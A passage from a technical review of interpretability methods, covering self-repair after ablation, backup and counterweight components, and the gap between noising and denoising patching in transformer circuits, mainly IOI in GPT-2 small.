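One of the mechanisms involves no other component at all. In Pythia models, the heads and the MLP block of a layer work in parallel, so only the final normalisation reads the output of a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda found repair even for such heads. Let $S$ be the scale by which the normalisation divides the stream in the intact run, and $S'$ the scale after the ablation. For a last-layer head,

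$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE.$$

If the correct token has a logit of 15 and the ratio $S/S'$ rises to 1.02, removing a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by

$$0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21.$$

A 2 per cent change in scale is enough to produce the repair in the earlier example. The scale tends to shrink because a head with a large direct effect often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing its output shortens the stream, and the replacement is unlikely to lengthen it again. Dividing by the smaller scale then amplifies everything the other components wrote.

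How often this happens depends on the replacement value. Rushing and Nanda tested a last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91 per cent of these tokens with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been increasing it. Normalisation alone can reverse the sign of a zero-ablation result, though they note that the effect of zeroing isn't always so extreme.

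"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" estimates that normalisation may account for about 30 per cent of the repair of direct effects. It traces another part to a small set of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of an attention head's output and do so less when the head is ablated, an effect it calls anti-erasure. The neurons involved differ from prompt to prompt.

### Finding backups by ablating twice

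A researcher who has ablated a component may want to know which others took over. Gong and colleagues zero each candidate head twice, first in the intact model and then in a model without the name movers, and look for heads whose effect has grown. Let $\delta_u$ be the change in the logits from ablating head $u$ alone, and $\delta_{u|S}$ the further change from ablating it once the set $S$ is gone. The conditional score is

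$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits as its variance across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model and averaging over prompts. Raising every logit equally counts as no change because it does not affect the probabilities. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores about zero, however important it is.

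Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model can miss a backup completely. In their example, $q$ is 1 when the primary component is present and 0 when it is absent, the backup has activation $a = 1$, and the output depends on

$$q + (1-q)\,a.$$

While the primary component is present, $a$ is multiplied by zero, so ablating the backup doesn't change the output. The gradient of the output with respect to $a$ is also zero. A head with the same activation but no connection to the output would give the same results. Once the primary component is removed, the output equals $a$ and depends entirely on the backup.

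On IOI, the conditional score ranked the eight documented backups above the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941. The best gradient-based score from the intact model reached 0.665. Measuring each head's effect only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so much of the improvement comes from subtracting the effect the head had before the removal. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, with similar damage to the model, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed and not just on how much damage the removal does. The method is a good search tool but far from exact. Its top eight heads included four of the eight backups, and its top twenty included six.

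The backup heads in GPT-2 small are easier to identify without ablation than the ones in the proof. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output follows that of the name movers gave an AUROC of 0.93, and ranking them by their attention to "Mary" gave 0.96. These scores are high partly because all eight backups are in the last three layers. Among heads in those layers, the two scores fell to 0.78 and 0.79, while the conditional score stayed at 0.91. Ablating twice therefore does add information, but GPT-2 small doesn't reach the extreme case that the proof describes.

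The repair also involves more heads than the eight documented backup name movers. Gong and colleagues zeroed the name movers, then froze chosen heads at their intact outputs so they couldn't respond. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, and freezing the conditional score's top eight lowered it by 0.90. Freezing the top eight from the best gradient-based score, none of which was a documented backup, lowered it by 1.36.

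Gong and colleagues repeated the search with four replacement values. The table gives the AUROC for finding the documented backups.

| Replacement value | Single ablation | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Value from a random prompt and position | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random value with the same mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

The replacement value makes a difference of 0.15 to the ranking by single ablation but only 0.03 to the conditional ranking. The subtraction may explain the smaller difference. If zeroing a head removes a constant that the network needs, the harm occurs with and without the name movers, so most of it cancels. But all four rows insert a constant, because Gong and colleagues drew even the random values once per head and used them for every prompt. They didn't try a fresh donor for each prompt, or counterfactual patching.

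The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Gong and colleagues ablated four groups of heads, using three kinds of prompt for each, and compared the score with the repair they measured by freezing single heads. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. They also removed the four main induction heads from eight other models, together with ten more heads chosen by each method. In every model, removing the heads chosen using the conditional score did more damage than removing random ones, by an average factor of 6.70. The average factor for the best gradient-based score from the intact model was 6.86, so the conditional score's large advantage on IOI did not appear in these models.

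### Opposition that was already there

Ahmad and colleagues argue that a network can compensate for an ablated component without switching anything on. In their account, some later units already counteract the component in the intact model, and ablating the component removes that effect. Copy suppression and anti-erasure fit this description, which Ahmad and colleagues propose as the general explanation.

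They tested it on their true-or-false task, where the core is the one or two neurons behind about half of the verdict. They set the core to a chosen dose, with +1 again standing for its own value and −1 for its value on the partner statement. With the core held there, they replaced a later unit's activation with the one it has on the partner statement, whose core they had set to the mirror-image dose. The resulting fall in the model's preference for the right verdict is the unit's contribution $E(\lambda)$ at dose $\lambda$. It is negative if the unit works against the right verdict. They propose that

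$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The constant "own" is what the unit contributes from other sources, and the slope $\gamma$ describes how it passes on the core's signal. A unit is a relay if its slope is positive and a counterweight if its slope is negative. A counterweight subtracts most from the verdict when the core is at full strength. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B-it that promotes the word "wrong" contributed −2.1 in the intact model and +1.1 when the core had its partner's value, counting true and false statements together.

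Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to choose units that promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "fake". Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The proportion applies only to units selected in this way.

They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1. A good fit at these doses says little about the shape of the response. Suppose a unit adds its response $f$ to the core's value to its response to everything else. With $m$ as the midpoint and $\Delta$ as the contrast between the two core values, its contribution is a constant plus a multiple of

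$$f\!\left(m - \tfrac{\lambda\Delta}{2}\right) - f\!\left(m + \tfrac{\lambda\Delta}{2}\right).$$

This expression is zero at $\lambda = 0$ and has opposite values at +1 and −1, so the three points lie on a straight line whatever the shape of $f$.

The doses of +½ and −½, which Ahmad and colleagues measured after fixing the lines, are a better test. The lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance at these doses, depending on the model, and the typical error was 9 per cent of a unit's range. A curve with a quadratic term predicted the same points more accurately, as did joining neighbouring measurements. The response is therefore smooth and roughly straight, but bends a little. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their data don't single out a line.

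They also predicted the strength of the coupling from the weights, by comparing the direction in which the core writes with the directions that each later unit reads. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of $\gamma$ ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The alignment doesn't predict the sign of $\gamma$, so it doesn't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It predicts the size of a unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the size of $\gamma$. Strongly coupled units therefore tend to be directly connected to the core, but this could equally be true of a backup that switches on.

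Compensation varied greatly between models. Giving the core its partner's value lowered Gemma's total verdict strength by 5.1 units, while the "wrong" neuron's contribution rose by 3.2. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same change lowered verdict strength by 4.1 units, but the featured counterweight's contribution rose by only 0.14.

The main experiments cover one task, with measurements at a single answer position. Ahmad and colleagues also tested IOI in GPT-2 small, where they varied the dose of two name movers. Of the ten heads of the published circuit in later layers, seven followed the law. All seven were counterweights, including the third name mover and several backups. The copy-suppression head had a slope of −0.886, seven times as steep as the next steepest.

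### Switching on or always pulling

Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers gradually by scaling down their outputs. At each step, they measured how much the logit difference fell when they also ablated a documented backup.

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Further fall from ablating a backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

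The effect grows by 0.014 or 0.015 at every step. A switch that turned on only when the damage passed a certain level would have produced a flat stretch followed by a jump. But the table averages over eight heads and many prompts, and switches with different thresholds could average out to a straight line. Measurements of single heads on single prompts would show whether that happened here.

Even a straight line for every head wouldn't decide between the two accounts. In the example Gong and colleagues use for their proof, ablating the backup changes the output by $(1-q)a$. With $a = 1$, this is $1-q$, a straight line that starts at zero when the primary component is intact. If $q$ is read as the dose, this line also fits the law of Ahmad and colleagues, with "own" equal to 1 and $\gamma$ equal to −1. On that reading, the perfectly dormant backup is a counterweight whose two terms happen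 to cancel in the intact model.

The accounts differ over small changes to the component near normal operation, which a counterweight should react to but a backup with a threshold should not. The gradual removal favours a standing connection, at least on average, because removing the first 25 per cent of the component already produced about a quarter of the growth.

Strengthening the component would be another useful test. If the name movers' output were raised above normal, a counterweight should subtract more, but a backup that is off should stay off. Neither study tried this. Gong and colleagues only weakened the name movers, and Ahmad and colleagues used doses that ran from the normal value to the opposite value and beyond.

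A unit's contribution in the intact model also matters. The neuron in Gemma already lowers the right verdict there, so it clearly has some opposition that can be released. The backup name movers don't fit this picture as a group. Ablating one in the intact model lowers performance by 0.047 on average, so they already help a little, and they help more when the name movers are gone. One can describe this as a larger contribution partly cancelled by a signal from the name movers, but we can measure only the sum in the intact model.

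The studies disagree about head 6 of layer 10. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical dormant backup because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when they zero the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found that its slope, −0.012 with a standard error of 0.007, was too small to distinguish from zero. Under a second way of choosing the reference values, all ten later heads had reliable slopes, including this one.

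The third name mover, which only Gong and colleagues removed, doesn't explain the difference. It runs in parallel with head 6 in the same layer, so it can't affect what head 6 reads. The studies used different replacements, and one measured the head's direct contribution while the other measured its total effect. They don't settle whether this head is dormant or only weakly coupled. Ahmad and colleagues say their results don't rule out components that become active only after an ablation.

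Two of the documented backups, heads 0 and 7 of layer 9, can't respond to the loss of the name movers. Two of the name movers are in the same layer and the third is in the next one, so ablating them doesn't change the output of these two backups. If the backups' direct contribution to the logits grows, the final normalisation must be the cause. Their total effect can also grow because later layers treat the same output differently. Neither "switching on" nor "releasing opposition" accurately describes these heads.

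### How much of the repair is normalisation

All three studies estimated how much of the compensation comes from normalisation, and their figures look hard to reconcile.

| Study | Intervention | What the share refers to | Share due to normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | resampling one head on ordinary text | repair of the head's direct effect | possibly 30% |
| Gong and colleagues | zeroing three name movers on IOI | growth in the backups' conditional score | about 19% |
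| Ahmad and colleagues | moving core neurons towards or past the opposite value | change in the contribution of three counterweights | at most 4.5% |

When Gong and colleagues repeated the ablations with every normalisation scale fixed at its value in the intact network, the backups kept 81 per cent of their growth. The average score of the other heads fell from about zero to −0.030, so rescaling had been making many unrelated heads look more important. Fixing the scales also raised the AUROC for finding the backups from 0.941 to 0.983.

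Ahmad and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the effect of rescaling from how much the final scale changed, using 50 pairs of statements in each of three models. The limit was 0.6 per cent within the natural range of the core neurons and reached 4.5 per cent only at the strongest overshoot. They point out that rescaling multiplies a contribution by a positive number, so it could not turn the Gemma neuron's contribution against the right verdict into one in its favour.

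The low figure does not refute the higher ones. Zeroing a head usually shortens the residual stream, whereas Ahmad and colleagues replaced a natural value with another natural value or a larger one, which need not shorten it. They say that their limit doesn't apply to deletion. Their result rules out normalisation as the explanation for the sign changes they observed, but anyone who uses zero, mean or resample ablation still has to control for it.

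### Repair under different replacement values

Self-repair makes a component look less important, but it doesn't necessarily make ablation methods disagree. The earlier worked example can show why. Its component outputs $a = 10 + s$ for a label $s$ of +1 or −1. We add a later counterweight that outputs $-0.5(a - 10)$, and the rest of the network now supplies $3.5s - 10$, so the intact margin is still 4. For an input with $s = +1$, the component outputs 11 and the counterweight outputs −0.5.

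The table shows how much each replacement removes directly and how much the counterweight restores. In the last column, the counterweight levels off at −0.5 and +0.5, its most extreme outputs on natural inputs.

| Value in the component's place | Direct loss | Offset, straight-line response | Offset, response that levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| the average, 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| the output for the opposite label, 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
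| zero | 11 | 5.5 | 1 |

If the counterweight's response is linear, it cancels half of the loss whatever the replacement. Every method then measures half of the component's direct effect, and the ratio between their results is the same as it would be without the counterweight. If the response levels off, the counterweight still cancels half of the loss under mean ablation but only an eleventh of it under zero ablation. The component then looks more important under zero ablation partly because the counterweight has reached its limit.

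Most of the 68 units that Ahmad and colleagues studied levelled off, and only 10 stayed on their lines once the core had gone past its partner's value. Zero ablation can put a component well outside that range. Normalisation tends to have the opposite effect, because zeroing a head can change the scale more than inserting its average does. Researchers have to measure which effect matters more for each component.

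With random donors, each draw in the example gives either no loss and no repair, or a loss of 2 and a repair of 1. The average repair is 0.5, the same as under mean ablation, but no single run has that value. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that this kind of variation, which earlier work had interpreted as noise, reflects the spread of the donors and a fixed coupling. This could explain some of the scatter that Rushing and Nanda found between tokens, but Ahmad and colleagues did not test it on that data. Rushing and Nanda also drew their donors from unrelated text, where the inserted values don't fall neatly into two groups.

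## Why noising and denoising rank components differently

Backup heads also explain why patching the same component can give opposite results in the two directions. Suppose that components A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and that the behaviour $Y$ appears if at least one of them outputs 1 (a logical OR). Denoising A puts its clean value into the corrupted run, so A outputs 1, B outputs 0, and the behaviour returns. Noising A puts its corrupted value into the clean run, where B still outputs 1, so the behaviour survives. Noising therefore suggests that A makes no difference, even though denoising A alone restores the behaviour.

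The results reverse if the behaviour needs both components (a logical AND). Restoring A alone then does not recover the behaviour, while corrupting A alone destroys it.

| How A and B combine | Clean run | Corrupted run | A denoised | A noised | Effect of denoising | Effect of noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
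| Sum | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The interaction is the effect of noising minus the effect of denoising. It is zero when the two components simply add.

Heimersheim and Nanda use the OR and AND circuits to show that neither noising nor denoising finds every component. They then describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising picks out the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising picks out only the neuron, because restoring the head still leaves "Peace" corrupted. The neuron's clean value includes the effects of earlier components, so denoising tends to pick out components late in a chain.

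### The interaction as a measured quantity

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure this gap in real networks. They borrow their terms from causal mediation analysis, the part of statistics that splits an effect according to the routes it takes. Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted prompt and $M$ the component, so that $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the output on the clean prompt with the component's corrupted value in place. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), and noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE):

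$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a'), \qquad \text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')).$$

The interaction is the difference between them:

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').$$

(The names vary between authors. Judea Pearl, who defined the natural indirect effect in 2001, used that name for what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure one.)

Noising and denoising swap the component between the same two values, but the background, meaning the state of the rest of the network, is clean in noising and corrupted in denoising. A transformer always has such a background because the residual stream carries information around every component and later layers process the total. "Pure" means only that this background stays corrupted, so the pure effect still depends on which corrupted prompt the experimenter chose.

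How large can the interaction be? Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in the rest of the residual stream at the same point, and $\Psi$ the function that later layers apply to the stream to produce the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|.$$

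The matrix $\bar{H}$ contains the second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the states between the four runs, so it measures how curved the later computation is. The AND circuit is the product $AB$, whose mixed second derivative is 1. Both changes are also 1, so the interaction is 1. For the OR circuit, $A + B - AB$, the interaction is −1. If $\Psi$ is affine, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs, all second derivatives are zero, so there is no interaction, however far apart the activations are.

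The bound allows a large interaction when the prompts are very different, but doesn't guarantee one. For six IOI heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched value from its clean to its corrupted state, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

They found almost no interaction between components in many of the artificial networks that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods. Tracr, a tool that turns a written program into a transformer, stores each of the program's variables in its own directions of the residual stream, so the effects of different components usually add. In 99 of 129 such networks, every interaction was smaller than 0.00001. A method can therefore do well on these tests without having to handle interactions.

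### How far the rankings diverge

The table gives the rank correlation between the average noising and denoising effects of the attention heads in GPT-2 small.

| Task and corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, singular exchanged for plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Completing a later year, starting year changed to end in 01 | 0.513 |
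| IOI, unrelated names with none repeated | 0.509 |

In larger models, the correlation fell to 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names (GPT-2 medium) and 0.10 for the task with years (GPT-2 XL).

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the order to how similar the prompts are, which fits their bound. Symmetry may also contribute. When the two names swap, the corrupted prompt is itself an ordinary IOI prompt with the opposite answer. Noising a head in one pair is therefore the same experiment as denoising it in the reversed pair, and the interaction has the opposite sign in the reversed pair. If the data contain each pair and its reverse equally often, the average interaction is zero even when the individual interactions are large. A high correlation between averages is therefore weak evidence that a head's effect is stable on each prompt.

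The low correlations also need some caution, because most heads have almost no effect on the task, and a rank correlation gives their order as much weight as the order of the important heads. Larger models have more such heads, which may explain part of the fall in correlation.

### Three patterns on IOI

The results for individual heads are more informative. The effects below are averages over 1,000 IOI prompts, each paired with a prompt that uses the same template with unrelated names.

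| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| Layer 10, head 0 | name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| Layer 3, head 0 | duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
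| Layer 4, head 11 | previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9 of layer 9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, but its interaction cancels most of it:

$$2.575 - 2.281 = 0.294.$$

It ranks only 12th by noising. The next name mover, head 6 of layer 9, falls from 2nd to 142nd, and its noising effect is negative, so the model does better on average without it.

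When a negative interaction shrinks a helpful head's effect in this way, Vaidyanathan and colleagues call it backup compensation. Copy suppression by head 7 of layer 10 probably also plays a large part. Ablating the three name movers raises this head's noising effect from −1.25 to +0.27. The dependence works both ways, so the effect of ablating the name movers is 1.52 larger when head 7 is already ablated. The prompt in the corrupted run doesn't contain "Mary", so when an experimenter restores a name mover there, the suppression head has no earlier "Mary" to attend to.

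Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads show the opposite pattern. Restoring them alone has almost no effect, but the clean run depends on them. S-inhibition heads behave similarly, with denoising effects of at most 0.254. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these mechanisms context-specific. A signal to ignore "John" can't help the model choose "Mary" over "John" if the prompt contains neither name.

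S-inhibition heads look sufficient with a different corrupted prompt. Zhang and Nanda replaced only the second "John", and restoring the S-inhibition heads as a group recovered all of the lost logit difference. Both names were still in the prompt, so the name movers had something to copy. However, a result for a group isn't directly comparable with results for single heads.

The negative name movers show the third pattern. They have negative denoising effects and positive interactions, so they do harm in both runs but slightly less in the clean one.

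Because of these patterns, each ranking misses a different part of the 26-head circuit. The top 26 heads by noising include all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, but the top 26 by denoising include only one of them. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising.

Choosing prompts on which the rankings agree doesn't solve the problem. The rankings nearly agree when the paired prompts have swapped names, but noising then ranks all four induction heads outside the top 26. Both prompts in each pair repeat a name, so patching between them doesn't test for the signal that a name has occurred twice.

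### What the sign of an interaction can show

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the connections in a circuit by comparing the results of noising and denoising. It builds one circuit with each method, then labels a connection AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both.

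To check the labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two connections of the same type into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR connection did little damage, while removing a second ADDER connection clearly increased the damage. The OR connections into a component also came almost entirely from heads with the same function, as expected if those heads are interchangeable.

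The labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit includes many more connections than the denoising circuit, some true ADDER connections appear only in the noising circuit and get the label AND. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits about the same number of connections. This reduces the problem, but it means they assume that the right sizes match. The proportions also varied with the search method. One method found nearly equal numbers of the three types, while another found far more ADDER connections, so the counts are weak evidence about the network itself.

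A negative interaction doesn't prove that a head is a backup, either. To find out whether two particular components can replace each other, an experimenter has to ablate both. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction as the loss from ablating both together minus the sum of the two separate losses:

$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = \big[Y(\varnothing) - Y(\{A,B\})\big] - \text{NIE}(A) - \text{NIE}(B).$$

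Here $Y(\{A,B\})$ is the output on the clean prompt when both components have their corrupted values, and $Y(\varnothing)$ is the output when neither does. For the OR circuit, the joint loss is 1 and each separate loss is 0, so the cross-interaction is +1. For the AND circuit, all three losses are 1, so the cross-interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$. These signs are the reverse of those for INT, which is easy to overlook when comparing results.

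The four backup heads that most resemble name movers all have negative INT. If they stood in for the name movers, their noising effects should grow when the name movers are ablated, but for three of the four the effect changed by less than 0.02. The effect changed more for other backups, such as head 2 of layer 10, which has an INT of only −0.07 but whose noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 2 of layer 11 has an INT of almost zero, and its noising effect went from −0.36 (hurting the task) to 0.24 (helping it).

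INT compares a head with everything else that changes between the prompts, so it can't identify which other component is responsible. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove the effect of later components by holding some of them at their clean values during noising. In ordinary noising, the backup name movers had a larger effect than the name movers (0.74 against 0.14). With later heads held fixed, the name movers had the larger effect (1.16 against 0.60). The paper attributes the name movers' low original score to the backups. However, holding later heads fixed can also stop the negative name movers from responding, so the reversal shows that later heads mask the name movers' effect, but not how much of the masking is due to the backups.

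All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have negative cross-interactions, as expected for an AND gate. The eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover fit neither gate. Their cross-interactions are all positive, as they would be for redundant heads, but these heads aren't interchangeable. For example, ablating head 6 of layer 8, an S-inhibition head, roughly halves the harm done by head 7 of layer 10, a negative name mover, from −1.25 to −0.62, and this reduction makes the interaction positive.

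An interaction of zero can also be misleading. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of three components have their clean values, and 0 otherwise. Denoising one component raises the output from 0 to 1, and noising one lowers it from 1 to 0. Both effects are 1, so INT is 0. But if exactly one of the other two components is clean, restoring this component lowers the output from 1 to 0.

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) use this function to prove that standard pairwise scores can't separate redundancy from synergy, where components contribute only in combination. They instead record how much a component helps alone, in its least favourable context, and in its most favourable context. On IOI, they found that head 6 of layer 9 makes predictions worse in its least favourable context, which agrees with the negative noising effect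 of the same name mover. The drawback is that the number of contexts doubles with every component added.

### Ablating every head or only the circuit

Interactions between groups can be large enough to make a bigger ablation less harmful than a smaller one. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit with their values from the prompts with unrelated names, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompts, so a few outliers can't explain the result.

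The other 118 heads cause this. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. The cross-interaction between the two groups is the difference between these effects, −2.52. If the intact logit difference was near the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, ablating the circuit makes the logit for "John" about 1.2 higher than the logit for the right answer, while ablating every head makes the two nearly equal. The heads outside the circuit therefore help produce the right answer in the intact model but push towards the wrong one when the circuit is ablated. This complicates faithfulness tests, which ablate everything outside a circuit and treat the resulting loss as a fixed property of those components.

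Ablating components together can also cause a larger loss than the sum of their separate losses. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and backups together, the loss was 1.30, although the eleven separate losses add up to only 0.67. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a smaller case in the task where GPT-2 small completes a later year. Ablating the MLP block in layer 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The published account of this circuit had described the early MLP blocks as a chain, in which most blocks rely on the ones before them. In a pure chain, the joint loss would be smaller than the sum, so the two blocks must partly overlap in function.

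The MLP block experiment used mean ablation, for which a cross-interaction is well defined because every run starts from the clean prompt. INT isn't defined for mean ablation because two of its four runs start from a corrupted prompt that produces the replacement value, and no prompt produces the component's average. An experimenter can put the average into a clean run, but there is no corrupted run in which to restore the clean value. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation for their IOI knockouts, so those results can't show how much of a head's effect was interaction.

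Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose reporting the interaction as a diagnostic rather than trying to eliminate it. Ranking heads by denoising removes the interaction but omits most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Controlling for every interaction would require testing combinations of components, which is impractical in a large model. A large interaction indicates that a component's measured effect depends on the prompt or on other components, and that a ranking of single components may miss part of the mechanism. An experimenter who has already run both noising and denoising can calculate it without further runs. But the patterns would be much harder to interpret in an unfamiliar network than in the IOI circuit, where researchers already knew what the heads did.

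### Testing whether an effect carries over

Running both directions still changes only one component at a time. Kadu and colleagues ask what such experiments can't distinguish, however many of them a researcher runs. Let $a$ be the output of an upstream component and $b$ the output of a downstream one, each reduced to a single number, with $a_0$ the clean value of $a$. Patching the upstream component changes $a$ and lets the downstream one recompute. If it responds linearly, the network visits only states on the line $b = ma + c$. Patching the downstream component keeps $a$ at $a_0$. The expression

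$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

is zero in all of these states. A researcher could add any multiple of it to a theory of how the two outputs combine, and the theory would make the same predictions for every single patch. Its predictions for patching both components at once would change.

This ambiguity grows with the number of components. A cubic polynomial in two variables has 10 coefficients, and single patches leave 3 of those 10 dimensions undetermined. With five components, single patches leave 40 of 56 dimensions undetermined.

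Trained networks don't respond exactly linearly, so single patches always detect the expression at least slightly. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs with pairs of attention blocks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They calculated the expression's mean square over the states that each kind of experiment reached. This measures how visible the interaction would be if the network had it. In 171 of the 185 runs, the mean square was more than ten times larger when they patched both blocks at once than when they patched one at a time.

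Some randomly chosen polynomials also came close to a factor of ten, so that figure alone isn't very impressive. But in 180 of the 185 runs, the expression's ratio was higher than those of at least 95 per cent of random polynomials. These runs share prompts and tasks, so they aren't independent confirmations. They show that joint patching is much better placed to detect the interaction, but they don't show that the interaction exists.

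To measure an interaction directly, Kadu and colleagues use a four-point test. Let $L(u,v)$ be the logit difference when an S-inhibition head outputs $u$ and a name mover outputs $v$, with 0 standing for each head's clean output. The test calculates

$$T_C = \big[L(u,v) - L(u,0)\big] - \big[L(0,v) - L(0,0)\big].$$

This is the change in the name mover's effect after the S-inhibition head changes. A value of zero means the effect is the same as in the clean run.

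They applied the test to four S-inhibition heads and three name movers in GPT-2 small, with 256 combinations of outputs in each run. The typical size of $T_C$ in the median run was 0.007 logits, or 2.62 per cent of the name mover's typical effect. Individual combinations departed further, and the largest departure in each run had a median of 17.4 per cent across runs.

This seems to conflict with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found on the same task, but the four-point test fixes the name mover's output. S-inhibition heads affect the answer mostly by changing where name movers attend, and therefore what they write. A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose the name mover adds 1 to the logit difference when clean and 0 when corrupted, and the S-inhibition head affects the answer only through the name mover.

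| S-inhibition head | Name mover | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 1 |
| clean | corrupted | 0 |
| corrupted | recomputes its output | 0.4 |
| corrupted | held at its clean output | 1 |
| corrupted | corrupted | 0 |

The four-point test gives $(0 - 1) - (0 - 1) = 0$. The cross-interaction uses the run in which the name mover recomputes. Ablating the two heads separately gives losses of 0.6 and 1, and ablating both gives a loss of 1, so the cross-interaction is −0.6. The name mover depends heavily on the S-inhibition head even though later layers just add whatever the two heads write. Ahmad and colleagues also let later units recompute, which is one reason they could find strong coupling between components. The low figure also covers only one kind of connection, whereas the INT of a name mover includes its interactions with everything else that differs between the prompts.

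Kadu and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing the data, then registered a replication on 24 new prompts from eight templates. The interaction was small by both of their criteria in every template. They had also planned to compare the results with those for early heads that have no known role in IOI. In 157 of 268 control runs, the interaction was too small to distinguish clearly from numerical error, which left the comparison unresolved. Their registered rule required every criterion to pass, so they call the result exploratory.

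## Why whole-circuit tests depend most on the method

Experimenters can test a proposed circuit by ablating it and checking that the behaviour disappears (a knockout test), or by ablating everything else and checking that the behaviour remains (a keep-only test). They usually measure faithfulness with a keep-only test. For the IOI circuit, a knockout test overwrites 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, and a keep-only test overwrites the other 118.

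The number of overwritten heads matters because small differences between replacement values add up. Suppose that inserting the mean instead of zero shifts the logit difference by 0.02 per head, always in the same direction. The two methods then differ by 0.52 in the knockout but by 2.36 in the keep-only test, about two thirds of the model's usual logit difference of 3.56. If the shifts have random signs, they partly cancel, and the typical differences are only 0.10 and 0.22. Accuracy can also differ less between methods in a knockout, because once the model gets the answer wrong, further damage no longer lowers its accuracy.

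### Six choices behind one score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into such a test:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to overwrite components, single connections between them, or whole paths from input to output
- which replacement value to insert
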